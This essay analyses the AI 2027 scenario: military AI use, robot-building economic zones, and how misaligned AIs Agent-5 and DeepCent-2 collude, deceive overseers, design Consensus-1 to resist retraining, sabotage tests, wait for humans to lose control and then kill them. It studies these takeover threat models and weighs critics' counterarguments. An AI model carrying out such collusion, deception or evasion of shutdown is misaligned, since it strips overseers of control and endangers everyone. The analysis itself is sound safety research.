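American rules leave a lot of room for autonomy. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires testing of fully autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them. A version of the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill doesn't explain what that would involve. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes making semi-autonomous operation the default and requiring companies to prove that their systems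 allow human oversight before they win a contract. It argues that once a weapon is in use, it is largely too late to design oversight in.

The limit on AI is clearer for nuclear weapons. In 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI shouldn't have the authority to launch them. But the statement wouldn't stop an AI from giving a false warning that leads a human to launch one.

### Which of the four roles AI already fills

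AI's clearest role is in intelligence analysis. An analyst using AI produced the false report about the Chinese ship, and American forces rely heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that helps them search large amounts of data and find targets.

AI also gives commanders some advice. The Brennan Center, a legal think tank, cites reports that the Pentagon used AI in the Iran war to recommend hundreds of targets, locate them, rank them and assess whether attacking them was legal. This is narrower than Agent-5's job, which includes strategy for a whole war. Maven combines several kinds of software, so a frontier model isn't necessarily responsible for every recommendation.

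People still approved the attacks, but it is unclear how much they could check. According to Keating, Maven helped American forces strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams would have been working at once, so people may have spent longer than that on each target. One of the strikes hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children, probably because the system contained outdated data. Palantir has since changed Maven so that it rechecks its intelligence before recommending a target.

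Critics told a Washington hearing in September that AI may pick targets faster than people can verify them, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Israeli soldiers reportedly often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that chose bombing targets in Gaza, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time. Even if a person still approves every strike, real commanders could lose much of the control that commanders in AI 2027 knowingly give up when they remove humans from decisions.

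Humans still mostly control drones directly. Some drones can do part of their work alone, but Steckler describes a system of pilots, launch crews and narrow AI, which is far from one general model directing a swarm. The Pentagon's spending and its new command suggest it wants to close some of that gap.

There is less public evidence about weapons design. Biddle's account of the contracts mentions warfighting, decisions, logistics and intelligence, but none of these necessarily means that a frontier model is designing weapons. An engineer could use a model for calculations or code without the public hearing about it, but would still have to get the weapon built and tested.

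## How do special economic zones and robots free the AI from human labour?

By early 2028 most senior people in the American government trust Agent-5, and during the year its copies spread through the armed forces. But it still depends on people for almost all physical work. They make new chips when its old ones wear out, fuel the power stations, repair the cooling pumps, and run the firms that supply the parts, along with those firms' own suppliers. If everyone died in 2028, the power would soon fail and Agent-5 would stop working.

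People could also use this dependence against the AI. Workers could strike, or a government could cut off the electricity. To outlast humanity, an AI therefore needs machines that can do all these jobs, including building and repairing one another. In AI 2027, it gets them from special economic zones (SEZs), which governments open for their own reasons.

### How the zones work

The United States and China open special economic zones in 2028 to build weapons faster. Ordinary regulation doesn't apply there, and AI decides what to build, where to put it and who supplies whom. In a zone, one planner allocates the steel, transformers and electricians that a company elsewhere might have to compete for after waiting years for permits.

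Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in the zones, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay and a share in the business. Agent-5 instructs them through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. An electrician might see one cable light up, with an arrow to the terminal where it belongs. She can do the job without knowing what the machine is for, so she couldn't warn anyone if it had a dangerous purpose. Human engineers might not recognise the danger either, because the designs are generations ahead of their own.

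The zones make some consumer goods and some weapons, but they use most of their new capacity to build more capacity. Suppose a zone's factories produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves each year. Ignoring wear and tear, the zone grows by 20% a year if people consume four-fifths of the output and the rest goes into new factories, but by 80% if four-fifths goes into new factories.

Investors have good reason to pay for this. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour, and so would pay for itself in six weeks. Governments have a reason too. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* estimates that letting AI act autonomously, rather than only as a tool for people, would add an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to economic growth. The estimate assumes that the problem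 of keeping autonomous AI safe is already solved, and in AI 2027 officials wrongly believe that OpenBrain has solved it.

Binder also expects bans on such factories to fail, because one state could profit from the robots that its neighbour had banned. In the scenario, governments create special economic zones that allow the factories before this happens.

China made Shenzhen a special economic zone in 1980, opening it to foreign investors on special terms, and many countries have set up similar zones. Ordinary zones relax taxes, tariffs or regulations for businesses that people run. To match the zones in AI 2027, a government would also have to let an AI plan the zone's whole economy and put most of the output into more machines.

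OpenBrain could do part of this without external deployment. In the Slowdown ending it is worth $10 trillion, so it can buy the factories it needs with a fraction of a percent of its shares. Running them with Agent-5 would still be internal deployment. But OpenBrain can't waive regulations for itself, so the zones depend on officials who trust its advice.

### A million robots a month

By the end of 2028, the special economic zones in the Race ending produce a million new robots a month. Only the Slowdown ending explains that figure. In that ending, the United States and China announce zones in February 2028, and OpenBrain starts with car factories. The United States builds about a million cars a month. If OpenBrain bought a tenth of the factories and made one robot in place of each car, it would produce 100,000 robots a month. In the Slowdown ending, production is on track to reach a million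 a month by mid-2028.

The estimate of one robot per car is reasonable. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a car factory makes about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, and that a humanoid robot factory could make about 0.09 robots. By those figures, a tenth of America's car factories could make around 90,000 humanoids a month.

The next step, from 100,000 robots a month to a million, is much steeper. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. The AI Futures Project thinks a fully autonomous robot economy would double in about a year, and at that rate tenfold growth would take about three years and four months. In the Slowdown ending, it takes four or five months, so output has to double about every six weeks. If the Race ending's zones started at 100,000 robots a month in mid-2028, their output would have to double about every eight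 weeks.

These figures can all be right, because the one-year doubling time is for an economy that makes everything it needs, which the zones don't have to do in 2028. Most of the factories already exist, and converting all of America's car factories instead of a tenth of them would raise output tenfold without new buildings. The zones can also buy steel, motors and machine tools from the human economy, or strip its old equipment for parts. The AI Futures Project expects this trade to matter most at the start.

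The zones can convert each factory only once, and a robot economy that outgrows the human one can't keep relying on it. Growth in 2028 could therefore be very fast and then slow down to the rate at which robots can build everything themselves.

The definition of a robot also matters, because AI 2027's million robots a month include humanoids, self-driving vehicles and specialised equipment for assembly lines. Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of five kinds the world made in 2025. The monthly figures below are their annual totals divided by 12.

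| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Average per month | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1,300 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 6,800 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 48,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 1.3 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 2.8 million | 3.5 years |

The world already makes more than four million robots a month if vacuum cleaners and drones are included. Production of humanoids alone would have to rise 750-fold to match the scenario, which would take nearly five years even if output doubled every six months.

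Extrapolating that rate gives an output of about 64,000 humanoids in 2026. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Today's humanoids can't do much useful work. AI 2027 assumes a superintelligence will fix this by designing better robots and controlling them more skilfully.

### How fast did factories convert in wartime?

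In Appendix Q of the PDF edition, the AI Futures Project compares the zones to the United States' conversion of car factories to make planes and tanks during the Second World War. In the scenario, the conversion happens about five times faster because around a million superintelligences direct it. The project calls this a reasonable guess but is very uncertain about it.

Denain and Rivière collected figures on how fast wartime production grew. The last two columns of the table show how long tenfold growth would take at these historical rates and at five times these rates.

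| Product | Growth per year during the build-up | Time to grow tenfold | Time at five times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8-fold | 27 months | 5 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 4.5-fold | 18 months | 4 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.7-fold | 18 months | 4 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.9-fold | 43 months | 9 months |
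| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.7-fold | 52 months | 10 months |

If superintelligence makes the process five times faster, the American wartime record fits both endings fairly well. Without that speed-up, production would reach a million robots a month in 2029 or 2030 at the pace of American tanks and planes, and in 2031 or 2032 at the pace of the slower cases.

The wartime figures also make mobilisation look slightly more effective than it was, because American tank production was already growing 2.6-fold a year before the surge. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing and took four years to become an industry, even with huge government spending. Humanoid robots are closer to synthetic rubber in 1940 than to cars, because nobody yet makes them in large numbers.

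An AI could probably save a lot of time on planning and coordination. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. In AI 2027, a superintelligence could tell each worker by video which part to fit and track every delivery by phone. At five times the normal speed, the Louisville conversion would have taken about two months.

The AI Futures Project's real-life example of fast construction is Elon Musk, who built one of the world's largest datacentres in about a tenth of the usual time, according to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. The project takes the claim with "a massive grain of salt" and would have predicted much faster growth if it had fully believed Huang's claim. The example is also weak because one rich customer can get a datacentre built quickly by paying suppliers to prioritise it, but suppliers can't prioritise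 hundreds of new factories at once.

The supply of parts is a more specific problem. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that if robot makers bought the world's entire supply of the scarcest types of reducer, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Building 100,000 a month would take 2.4 times that supply, and a million a month would take 24 times.

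If demand for robots soared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think suppliers could plausibly increase reducer output 10- to 30-fold by the end of 2030. They think the world could then be making five to ten million humanoids a year, and that exceeding 15 million would require things to go unusually well. In AI 2027, annual production of all kinds of robots reaches 12 million in about one year instead of three.

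Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion, so their forecast doesn't directly contradict the scenario. A superintelligence might also design robots that need fewer reducers. Many factory jobs don't need legs or fingers, so an arm bolted to a workbench could do them with far fewer joints than a humanoid. But people still have to make the gears, and the machines that cut them, before the AI has enough robots to help.

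Finding workers would be easier. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. More people would be needed to make the parts. Zones that use high wages to attract many displaced workers could probably fill these jobs.

### Could robots double their own economy in a year?

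Once the zones run out of easy conversions, their growth depends on how quickly robots and factories can make more robots and factories. For comparison, Appendix Q notes that the world economy doubles about every 20 years, that countries such as China have sometimes doubled theirs in under ten, and that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year.

Tesla's factory in Shanghai, for example, has 4.5 million square feet of floor and makes 750,000 cars a year. The cars weigh about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons in total. The AI Futures Project estimates the factory's weight from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, the factory would weigh about 590,000 tons and would produce its own weight in cars in under five months. It would take even less time if the factory weighs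 less per square foot than a skyscraper, which is likely.

But a car factory makes cars rather than copies of itself, and it relies on mines, steel mills, power stations and parts makers that an independent robot economy would also have to copy. If these weighed five times as much as the factory, the whole system would weigh about 3.5 million tons and take more than two years to produce its own weight. The comparison makes a one-year doubling time seem possible, but the actual time depends on all the industries that supply the factory.

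Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has tried to count everything the factory depends on. He uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. They show, for example, how much ore, electricity and machinery it takes to make aluminium. Other tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns. From all these tables, Binder calculates how fast the whole system could expand if robots did all the work and all the output went into more capacity. The method goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann.

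Binder finds that such an economy could double about every year, using only the production methods of 2017. With construction delays, it would still double in well under two years. Robots and chips make up such a small part of total output that even a tenfold rise in their cost wouldn't slow growth much.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because it can't manufacture workers. A second factory is useless without people to staff it, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. If robots could do the work, reinvesting would make more sense. According to Binder, an economy with robot workers would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output.

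His result is the best support for the AI Futures Project's one-year figure, because it accounts for whole supply chains and doesn't need a superintelligence to invent anything. But it assumes that AI and robots can do every job in those 402 industries. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* reviews economists' models and similarly concludes that machines able to copy themselves would sharply raise growth even if they never improved their own technology.

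In Appendix Q, the AI Futures Project goes further. It thinks sufficiently advanced machines might eventually double as fast as plants and insects, which can take weeks, or bacteria, which can take hours. It imagines artificial algae that double twice a day and cover the oceans in two months. In the story itself, growth speeds up less, by about 1.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 30 times) over a few years, which would cut the doubling time from 20 years to about seven and a half months. Living things show that faster copying is physically possible, but not that an AI could design such machines within a year or two.

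### Why the start could be slow

Binder's one-year doubling time applies to an economy that has already reorganised itself to grow as fast as possible. The real economy makes plenty of clothes, restaurant meals and haircuts, but few of the machine tools that a robot economy needs most. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* explains that the economy would first have to make more of the equipment that produces other goods. Electricity is especially slow to expand, because power stations are expensive and the economy already uses a lot of power.

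In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production grows much faster, from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. AI 2027's robot numbers are therefore within a few years of Binder's, but in his model the zones have much less electricity than they would need to outgrow the human economy by 2030.

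Minerals probably wouldn't stop the growth, because mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing everything else. Oil would run short, but solar panels, batteries and nuclear power could replace it. Binder thinks that, at today's costs, this switch would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

Regulation is harder to predict. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review cited in Appendix Q, judges most objections to explosive growth unlikely to be decisive, but it leaves open how strictly governments would regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks would matter. The scenario assumes that regulation is waived inside the zones, but that wouldn't remove physical bottlenecks such as a shortage of electrical transformers.

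Many economists expect much slower growth. Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* pointed out that power plants, datacentres and robot factories take many years to build. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable guess. They expect an explosion in what AI can do, but think it will take a long time to show up in GDP.

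Korinek, Jones and colleagues are more open to fast growth in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). In the most extreme of their three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. But they model the automation of cognitive work, so their results tell us little about robots that build robots.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Binder counts physical output, while most economists forecast GDP, which weights goods by their prices. If robots became very cheap, making ten times as many would raise GDP less than tenfold. Services that people might still want from other people, such as haircuts and nursing, would make up more of the total. Physical output matters much more for Agent-5's purposes, since Agent-5 needs machines and electricity whatever their price.

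### What the authors think now

The AI Futures Project returned to the subject in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, which describes a deal in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. The deal is a recommendation, but the project intends its effects, including those on the economy, as predictions.

In an interview about the scenario, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo discusses an economy that grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33. Governments hold growth to one doubling a year by limiting computing power. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work, and everyone receives a dividend from what the machines produce.

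When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the scenario, a reader quoted a footnote in which world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. At that rate, GDP doubles about every 16 months. According to the footnote, growth would be faster without the treaty's strict limits on AI and robots.

The table compares these estimates. Where a source gives a growth rate, the doubling time follows from it.

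| Estimate | What grows | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World economy today | GDP | About 20 years |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | GDP | 14–18 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario in 2030 | GDP | 5 years |
| Binder, during the transition | Electricity | 4 years, then 2 years |
| Binder, fully automated economy | Physical output | 1 year, or somewhat under 2 with construction delays |
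| AI Futures Project, AI 2040 in 2032–33 | GDP | 13–14 months |
| AI Futures Project, AI 2027 | Autonomous robot economy | 1 year, or less with trade |

In AI 2040, the economy grows almost as fast as in AI 2027, but about four years later and with AI that is only as good as the best human experts. A treaty holds back AI and robots in AI 2040, so the delay doesn't show that the forecast for the zones in AI 2027 has been revised down. AI 2040 does imply that an economy can double in about a year without superintelligence. Superintelligence matters more for how soon the economy reaches that rate.

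### When could the AI do without people?

An economy can grow very fast and still need people. Binder considers what would happen if robots could do 19 out of 20 tasks. The people who had been doing those 19 could all move to the last one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He concludes that a few tasks robots can't do wouldn't hold growth back much.

Replacing human labour is much harder for an AI that plans to kill everyone. If repairing a certain kind of transformer still required people, the grid would start to fail soon after they died. The AI would have to automate nearly everything first, or store enough spare parts to last until it had. Producing a million robots a month is therefore weak evidence that the AI no longer needs people. A better test would be whether the zones could keep running for several years with no people or deliveries from outside.

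Chips might be the hardest part of that test. Appendix Q discusses cars, mines and solar panels, but not the chips that the AI runs on. Denain and Rivière note that makers of reducers work to tolerances of micrometres. Chipmakers work in nanometres and need clean rooms, so OpenBrain couldn't get a chip plant by converting a car factory. Binder's tables include the chip industry, and his results suggest that the cost of chips wouldn't slow growth much, but they don't show how soon robots could run a chip plant without human help.

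In the scenario, people become unnecessary by late 2029. The AI opens new zones around the world, early investors are already trillionaires, and most human work is a pretence. A few people still earn money from the robots, for example by finding old equipment to sell as scrap. People lose some of their influence over their own governments. As Binder points out, states have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, but a government that gets its income and its army from machines no longer needs citizens for either.

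After that, the scenario's robot economy seems to grow faster than its own figures imply. By early 2030, robots and factories fill all the zones and large parts of the ocean. If output had doubled once a year since the end of 2028, the zones would be making a little over two million robots a month. At Denain and Rivière's factory density, the assembly halls for that many humanoids would cover about ten square miles. Mines, power plants and parts factories would need far more space, but still far less than an ocean. To fill an ocean that soon, the robot economy would have to double every few weeks, as Appendix Q suggests it might eventually do.

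To survive without people, the AI only needs enough chips, power and robots to keep itself running, which is a much smaller economy than the one in the story. It can also wait, because in the story it would lose almost nothing by spreading into space a few years later. If electricity took until 2032 to double, as Binder's model suggests it might, the AI could wait longer before it acted, and people would have those extra years in which they could still switch it off.

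## How do the American and Chinese AIs turn these positions into a takeover?

By the end of 2028, Agent-5 advises the American government, helps run its armed forces and plans its robot factories. DeepCent-2, DeepCent's latest model, has much the same role in China. Each could still ruin the other's plans by starting a war or by telling its own government what the other is doing. In the Race ending they make a deal instead, and in 2029 they get both governments to sign a treaty that puts the deal into effect.

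### Why two AIs with different goals would bargain

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, DeepCent-2 is only slightly more capable than the best humans in early 2028 and well behind Agent-5, but it can tell what Agent-5 is up to because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. Nobody else really understands what is going on. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other's interests against humans.

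A deal makes sense for the two AIs because a war could destroy much of what they would be fighting over. Gatlen, a critic of AI 2027 on LessWrong, imagines a conflict with a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance that Agent-5 wins and a 10% chance that the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, wins. If each AI only wants as many resources as possible, war is worth 40% of everything to Agent-5 and 10% to DeepCent-2. An 80–20 split would give each twice as much. Any split that gave Agent-5 between 40% and 90% would leave both better off than a war.

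This reasoning would fail if anything good for one AI were equally bad for the other. But two AIs that each want laboratories and computers for their own research would both rather have part of the universe than be destroyed. Humans might also switch them off if they fought openly.

Neither AI has much reason to protect the country it works for. In the Slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 is willing to help overthrow the Chinese government for a few percent more of the resources in space.

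### The treaty of 2029

By 2029 the United States and China have huge stocks of new weapons. After a long debate in which AIs advise both sides, the two countries agree to stop the arms race and use AI peacefully. The AIs themselves propose the most important term, which is that a new model, Consensus-1, will replace them both.

Agent-5 and the Chinese AI design Consensus-1 and its chips together, and each country swaps its old chips for the new ones under international monitoring. The treaty is a compromise between the two AIs, and Consensus-1 inherits both their goals, although officials believe it will want America, China and everyone else to flourish. Because Agent-5 was built to serve Agent-4, the American side of the compromise serves Agent-4.

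The Slowdown ending has a similar treaty and explains the deception in more detail. The two AIs write a public agreement that gives both countries almost everything they want, and they make a secret one between themselves. Consensus-1 enforces both agreements, so inspectors who check that both countries are installing it unknowingly help enforce the secret one.

### How a joint replacement could bind two rivals

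Two countries struggle to make an arms treaty when each fears that the other will cheat. In Appendix P of the PDF edition, the AI Futures Project describes a possible solution in which the countries build an AI that is loyal to the treaty, then gradually replace their own AIs with it.

Suppose each country has 100 datacentres and has converted 30 of them. If America breaks the treaty, its remaining 70 have to fight those 30 as well as all 100 of China's, so it is outnumbered 130 to 70. Once each country has converted 80, a country that broke the treaty would be outnumbered 180 to 20. Breaking the treaty therefore becomes more dangerous as more datacentres are converted, even if the two governments still hate each other.

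Either country could hide a few datacentres, but the converted ones would be tasked with finding them. The risk is greater at the beginning, when each country has converted only one datacentre and a country that cheated would be outnumbered by just 101 datacentres to 99. In the Slowdown ending, both countries convert at the same pace so that neither gains an advantage, and they can start with their most important chips.

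With this method, neither country has to trust the other, but both still have to trust the new AI. Monitors can count chips and confirm that both sides have installed the same model, but they can't see the model's goals. Appendix P predicts that making an AI loyal to a treaty will be easy once people know how to align a superintelligence. In the Race ending, people never learn how, so they leave the design to two AIs that are working against them.

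The takeover is hard to reverse because of the same features that would protect an honest treaty. In the Slowdown ending, the new chips can't run any other AI, and Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later orders or attempts to retrain it. If Consensus-1 were misaligned, a government that became suspicious couldn't simply go back to an older model.

### Why Consensus-1 waits

Consensus-1 has no rival, but it doesn't attack until mid-2030. It prioritizes certain success over speed, and its chances improve as it gains more factories and trust.

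In the meantime, most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people who no longer work receive a generous income. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity. As weeks pass without a takeover, most people conclude that the AIs must be aligned.

Good behavior is weak evidence of loyalty, because a disloyal AI that was waiting for the right moment would behave well too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that Consensus-1 is disloyal, and that a disloyal AI would have a 1% chance of giving itself away each month. After a year with no sign of disloyalty, they should still put the chance that it is disloyal at about 28%.

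When the special economic zones run out of room in early 2030, Consensus-1 still asks for permission to expand into areas where people live. The factories cause pollution, and the AI Futures Project thinks people would have resisted the expansion earlier in the scenario. But by now trillions of dollars are at stake, and Consensus-1 has captured governments and the media. A mayor who objected to a factory might have to rely on Consensus-1 to measure the pollution, and the local newspaper might use Consensus-1 to check the figures. Consensus-1 easily gets permission and spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels.

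A refusal would have mattered in 2028, when the AIs still needed human workers and people might have been able to switch them off. By 2030 robots can do the work and humans have no force that could stop Consensus-1, so getting their permission only lets it avoid a fight. It stops asking for permission when people get in the way too much, and in mid-2030 it kills them all.

Max Harms largely agrees with this account up to the killing. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he says that AIs this capable would mostly avoid war and could probably design a successor that divided resources fairly. He thinks they might get a treaty as early as 2028. But he doesn't think Consensus-1 would need a special weapon to get rid of people. It could replace them with better tools and keep them as something like pets, or use ordinary robots to kill them.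 In any of these cases, humans would have lost control by the time the treaty was complete.

### Would the AIs find and keep such a bargain?

Gatlen accepts that the AIs might have good reasons to cooperate, but doubts they could ensure a deal would hold. DeepCent-2 would have to check the design of Consensus-1, even though Agent-5 is much more intelligent and has a strong incentive to cheat. OpenBrain's researchers faced roughly the same problem when they tried to check Agent-5, and if Agent-5 could fool them, it might fool DeepCent-2 as well.

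DeepCent-2 might accept the risk that Agent-5 will cheat, because war would be worse. If Agent-5 did cheat, Consensus-1 would serve only Agent-5, which would hurt DeepCent-2 but leave people no better off. The greater obstacle to the takeover is that DeepCent-2 might see the danger and refuse. Gatlen points out that a weaker AI could still do a lot of damage by getting China to bomb American datacentres or convincing the world to shut both AIs down.

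Combining the two AIs' goals could also be very difficult. Relying on intuition, Gatlen estimates a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to copy its own values accurately into another system. The task is easier in the Slowdown ending because Consensus-1 only has to enforce an agreed division of resources, which it can do without sharing either AI's goals.

Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery, with an 80% chance that Agent-5 survives and a 20% chance that the Chinese AI does. They wouldn't have to merge their goals, but they would still need a way to make sure the loser was deleted.

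The AIs also have to keep their promises until Consensus-1 is ready. Steven Veld considers this problem in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project's scenario with several close American rivals. In his story, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. DeepCent tells its own AI, Deep-1, to learn what it can from the copy, and Deep-1 secretly decides to work with it. Each would prefer to cooperate while that was useful and then betray the other, but they still need each other because neither can seize power alone.

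This works less well in AI 2027, where Agent-5 is far ahead and improving quickly. By mid-2028 its copies have done the equivalent of a century of work in six months. AI 2027 doesn't explain why Agent-5 keeps the bargain until the treaty. The most likely reason is that China has nuclear weapons and a growing robot army, so a war would be risky even against a much less intelligent opponent.

Veld's AIs later need a stronger guarantee, because they make a deal with Elara-3, an aligned American AI that could soon overtake them. They also choose to build a Consensus-1, but making enough chips for it takes nearly a year. Until the first of those chips are ready, the countries enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cutting the fast connections between the remaining chips, and the economy suffers badly. The swap in the Race ending looks much smoother.

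Veld acknowledges that the deal could have collapsed into a world war, and says he kept it intact largely because that version was easier to work out. He also tried an ending without Consensus-1, and another in which it enforced a treaty that protected many countries' interests, but ran into problems with both. He doesn't know whether those problems reflect something about the real world or only the limits of his imagination. Since he took the idea from AI 2027, his scenario isn't independent evidence for it.

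Kokotajlo thinks Veld's sequence of events is a little too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the project's tabletop exercises.

### Would their rivalry expose the plot?

Each AI knows that the other is disloyal, so either could warn people. The Slowdown ending suggests that a warning from a rival's AI might not achieve much. American diplomats tell China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. China suspects a trick and refuses, but agrees to run some tests designed by the American AI, Safer-4. DeepCent-2 passes, possibly because it has sabotaged the tests.

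The three stories end differently mainly because of whether the American AI is loyal.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Veld's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI | Agent-5, misaligned | Safer-4, aligned | Elara-3, aligned |
| AIs it bargains with | DeepCent-2 | DeepCent-2 | Deep-2 (an improved Deep-1) and Agent-4 |
| Who learns about the secret deal | Nobody | The White House | The White House |
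| How the AIs divide space | Not specified | Most goes to Safer-4 | 50% to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4, 25% to Elara-3 |
| What happens to people | They all die | They survive under an American-led world government | They survive under an American-led world government, but lose three-quarters of space |

In both stories with an aligned AI, that AI reports the other side's offer to the White House. The plot comes to light because one AI is honest, not because the AIs are rivals. Even then, the American government accepts the deal and keeps it secret rather than warning the world.

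Veld argues that more competition could still help, because with more companies at the frontier, at least one is more likely to build an aligned AI, though he says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Competition also makes it more likely that someone builds a misaligned AI.

Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that AIs find it harder to conspire when they differ in knowledge and ability and have opposing jobs, such as auditing one another. Adding more AIs can make it harder still. He is mainly discussing systems that answer questions, in an arrangement people designed to prevent collusion. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 have far more freedom, and there are only two of them. But his argument suggests that governments would be safer if several independent AIs checked each other before the governments signed a treaty like this one.

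Independent AIs could also help people resist an attack. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He notes that the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories, the second-strongest should be able to equip buildings with air filters and sensors that detect new diseases. These defences wouldn't need to be perfect, because an AI that already had a lot of power might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

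Buterin recognises that this depends on Consensus-1 not controlling local police and defence systems, being unable to hack them all, and not having persuaded people that they don't need defences. The treaty makes these conditions much harder to meet, because it replaces the two strongest AIs with one. A third AI would have to organise any defence, and it would need to be independent and not too far behind. The Race ending doesn't explain what happens to OpenBrain's American competitors, but in the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain takes over most of the computing power of the five largest. If it did the same in the Race ending, there might be no such AI left.

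## Which steps need the AI to be used outside the lab?

OpenBrain can build Agent-5 without letting anyone outside the company use it. After that, Agent-5's power depends on who else uses it. Some steps need only a few officials to use it, others need whole armies and industries, and hardly any need the public.

The answer also depends on what counts as a takeover. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings, defined it as a world in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In that world, even Donald Trump would have as little chance of stopping the systems as one person has of stopping the US military.

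An AI could reach that point while it still needed people to run its power stations. It would rule humanity, but killing everyone would cut off its electricity. In the Race ending, Consensus-1 has to keep running after almost everyone is dead, so it can't depend on human workers.

### The steps sorted by who has to use the AI

The table gives the widest use that each step needs, which is often narrower than the use it gets in the story.

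| Step | Date | Widest use it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain automates its research and trains Agent-4 | March to September 2027 | Internal only | The company does the work on its own chips |
| The Oversight Committee keeps Agent-4 | October 2027 | Internal only | Officials vote on the AI but don't have to use it |
| Agent-4 makes Agent-5 loyal to itself | November 2027 | Internal only | OpenBrain has Agent-4 design its successor |
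| Agent-5 wins the committee's trust | November 2027 | Internal only | Members see the work it does for the company |
| Agent-5 becomes the government's adviser | From December 2027 | A few officials | Cabinet members, legislators and commanders have to talk to it |
| Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 make a secret deal | 2028 | A few officials | Each needs influence that the other wants |
| Agent-5 spreads through the armed forces | 2028 | Whole institutions | Commanders have to give it weapons and authority |
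| The special economic zones build robots | 2028 | Whole institutions | Governments waive rules, investors pay and workers follow its instructions |
| OpenBrain releases Agent-5 | Mid-2028 | Mass public use | Anyone can use it |
| Consensus-1 replaces both countries' AIs | 2029 | Whole institutions | Both governments have to swap their chips |
| Consensus-1 builds where people live | Early 2030 | Whole institutions | Governments give permission |
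| Consensus-1 kills almost everyone | Mid-2030 | No new use | It already controls the factories and drones |

The only step that needs mass public use is the public release itself.

The secret deal between the two AIs is the hardest step to classify. AIs used only inside their companies might find a way to make contact, but neither could offer the other much until its own government relied on it.

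Theft doesn't fit any of these categories, because the stolen AI is used outside its company without the company deploying it. DeepCent gets Agent-2 in February 2027 because Chinese spies steal it, and no rule about what OpenBrain may release would have prevented that.

### What Agent-5 could do in December 2027

In December 2027, OpenBrain has only just given officials direct access to Agent-5. The AI Futures Project thinks Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup that month, because there is enough turmoil for it to create a pretext. But people could probably still switch it off, and a failed coup might stop it permanently.

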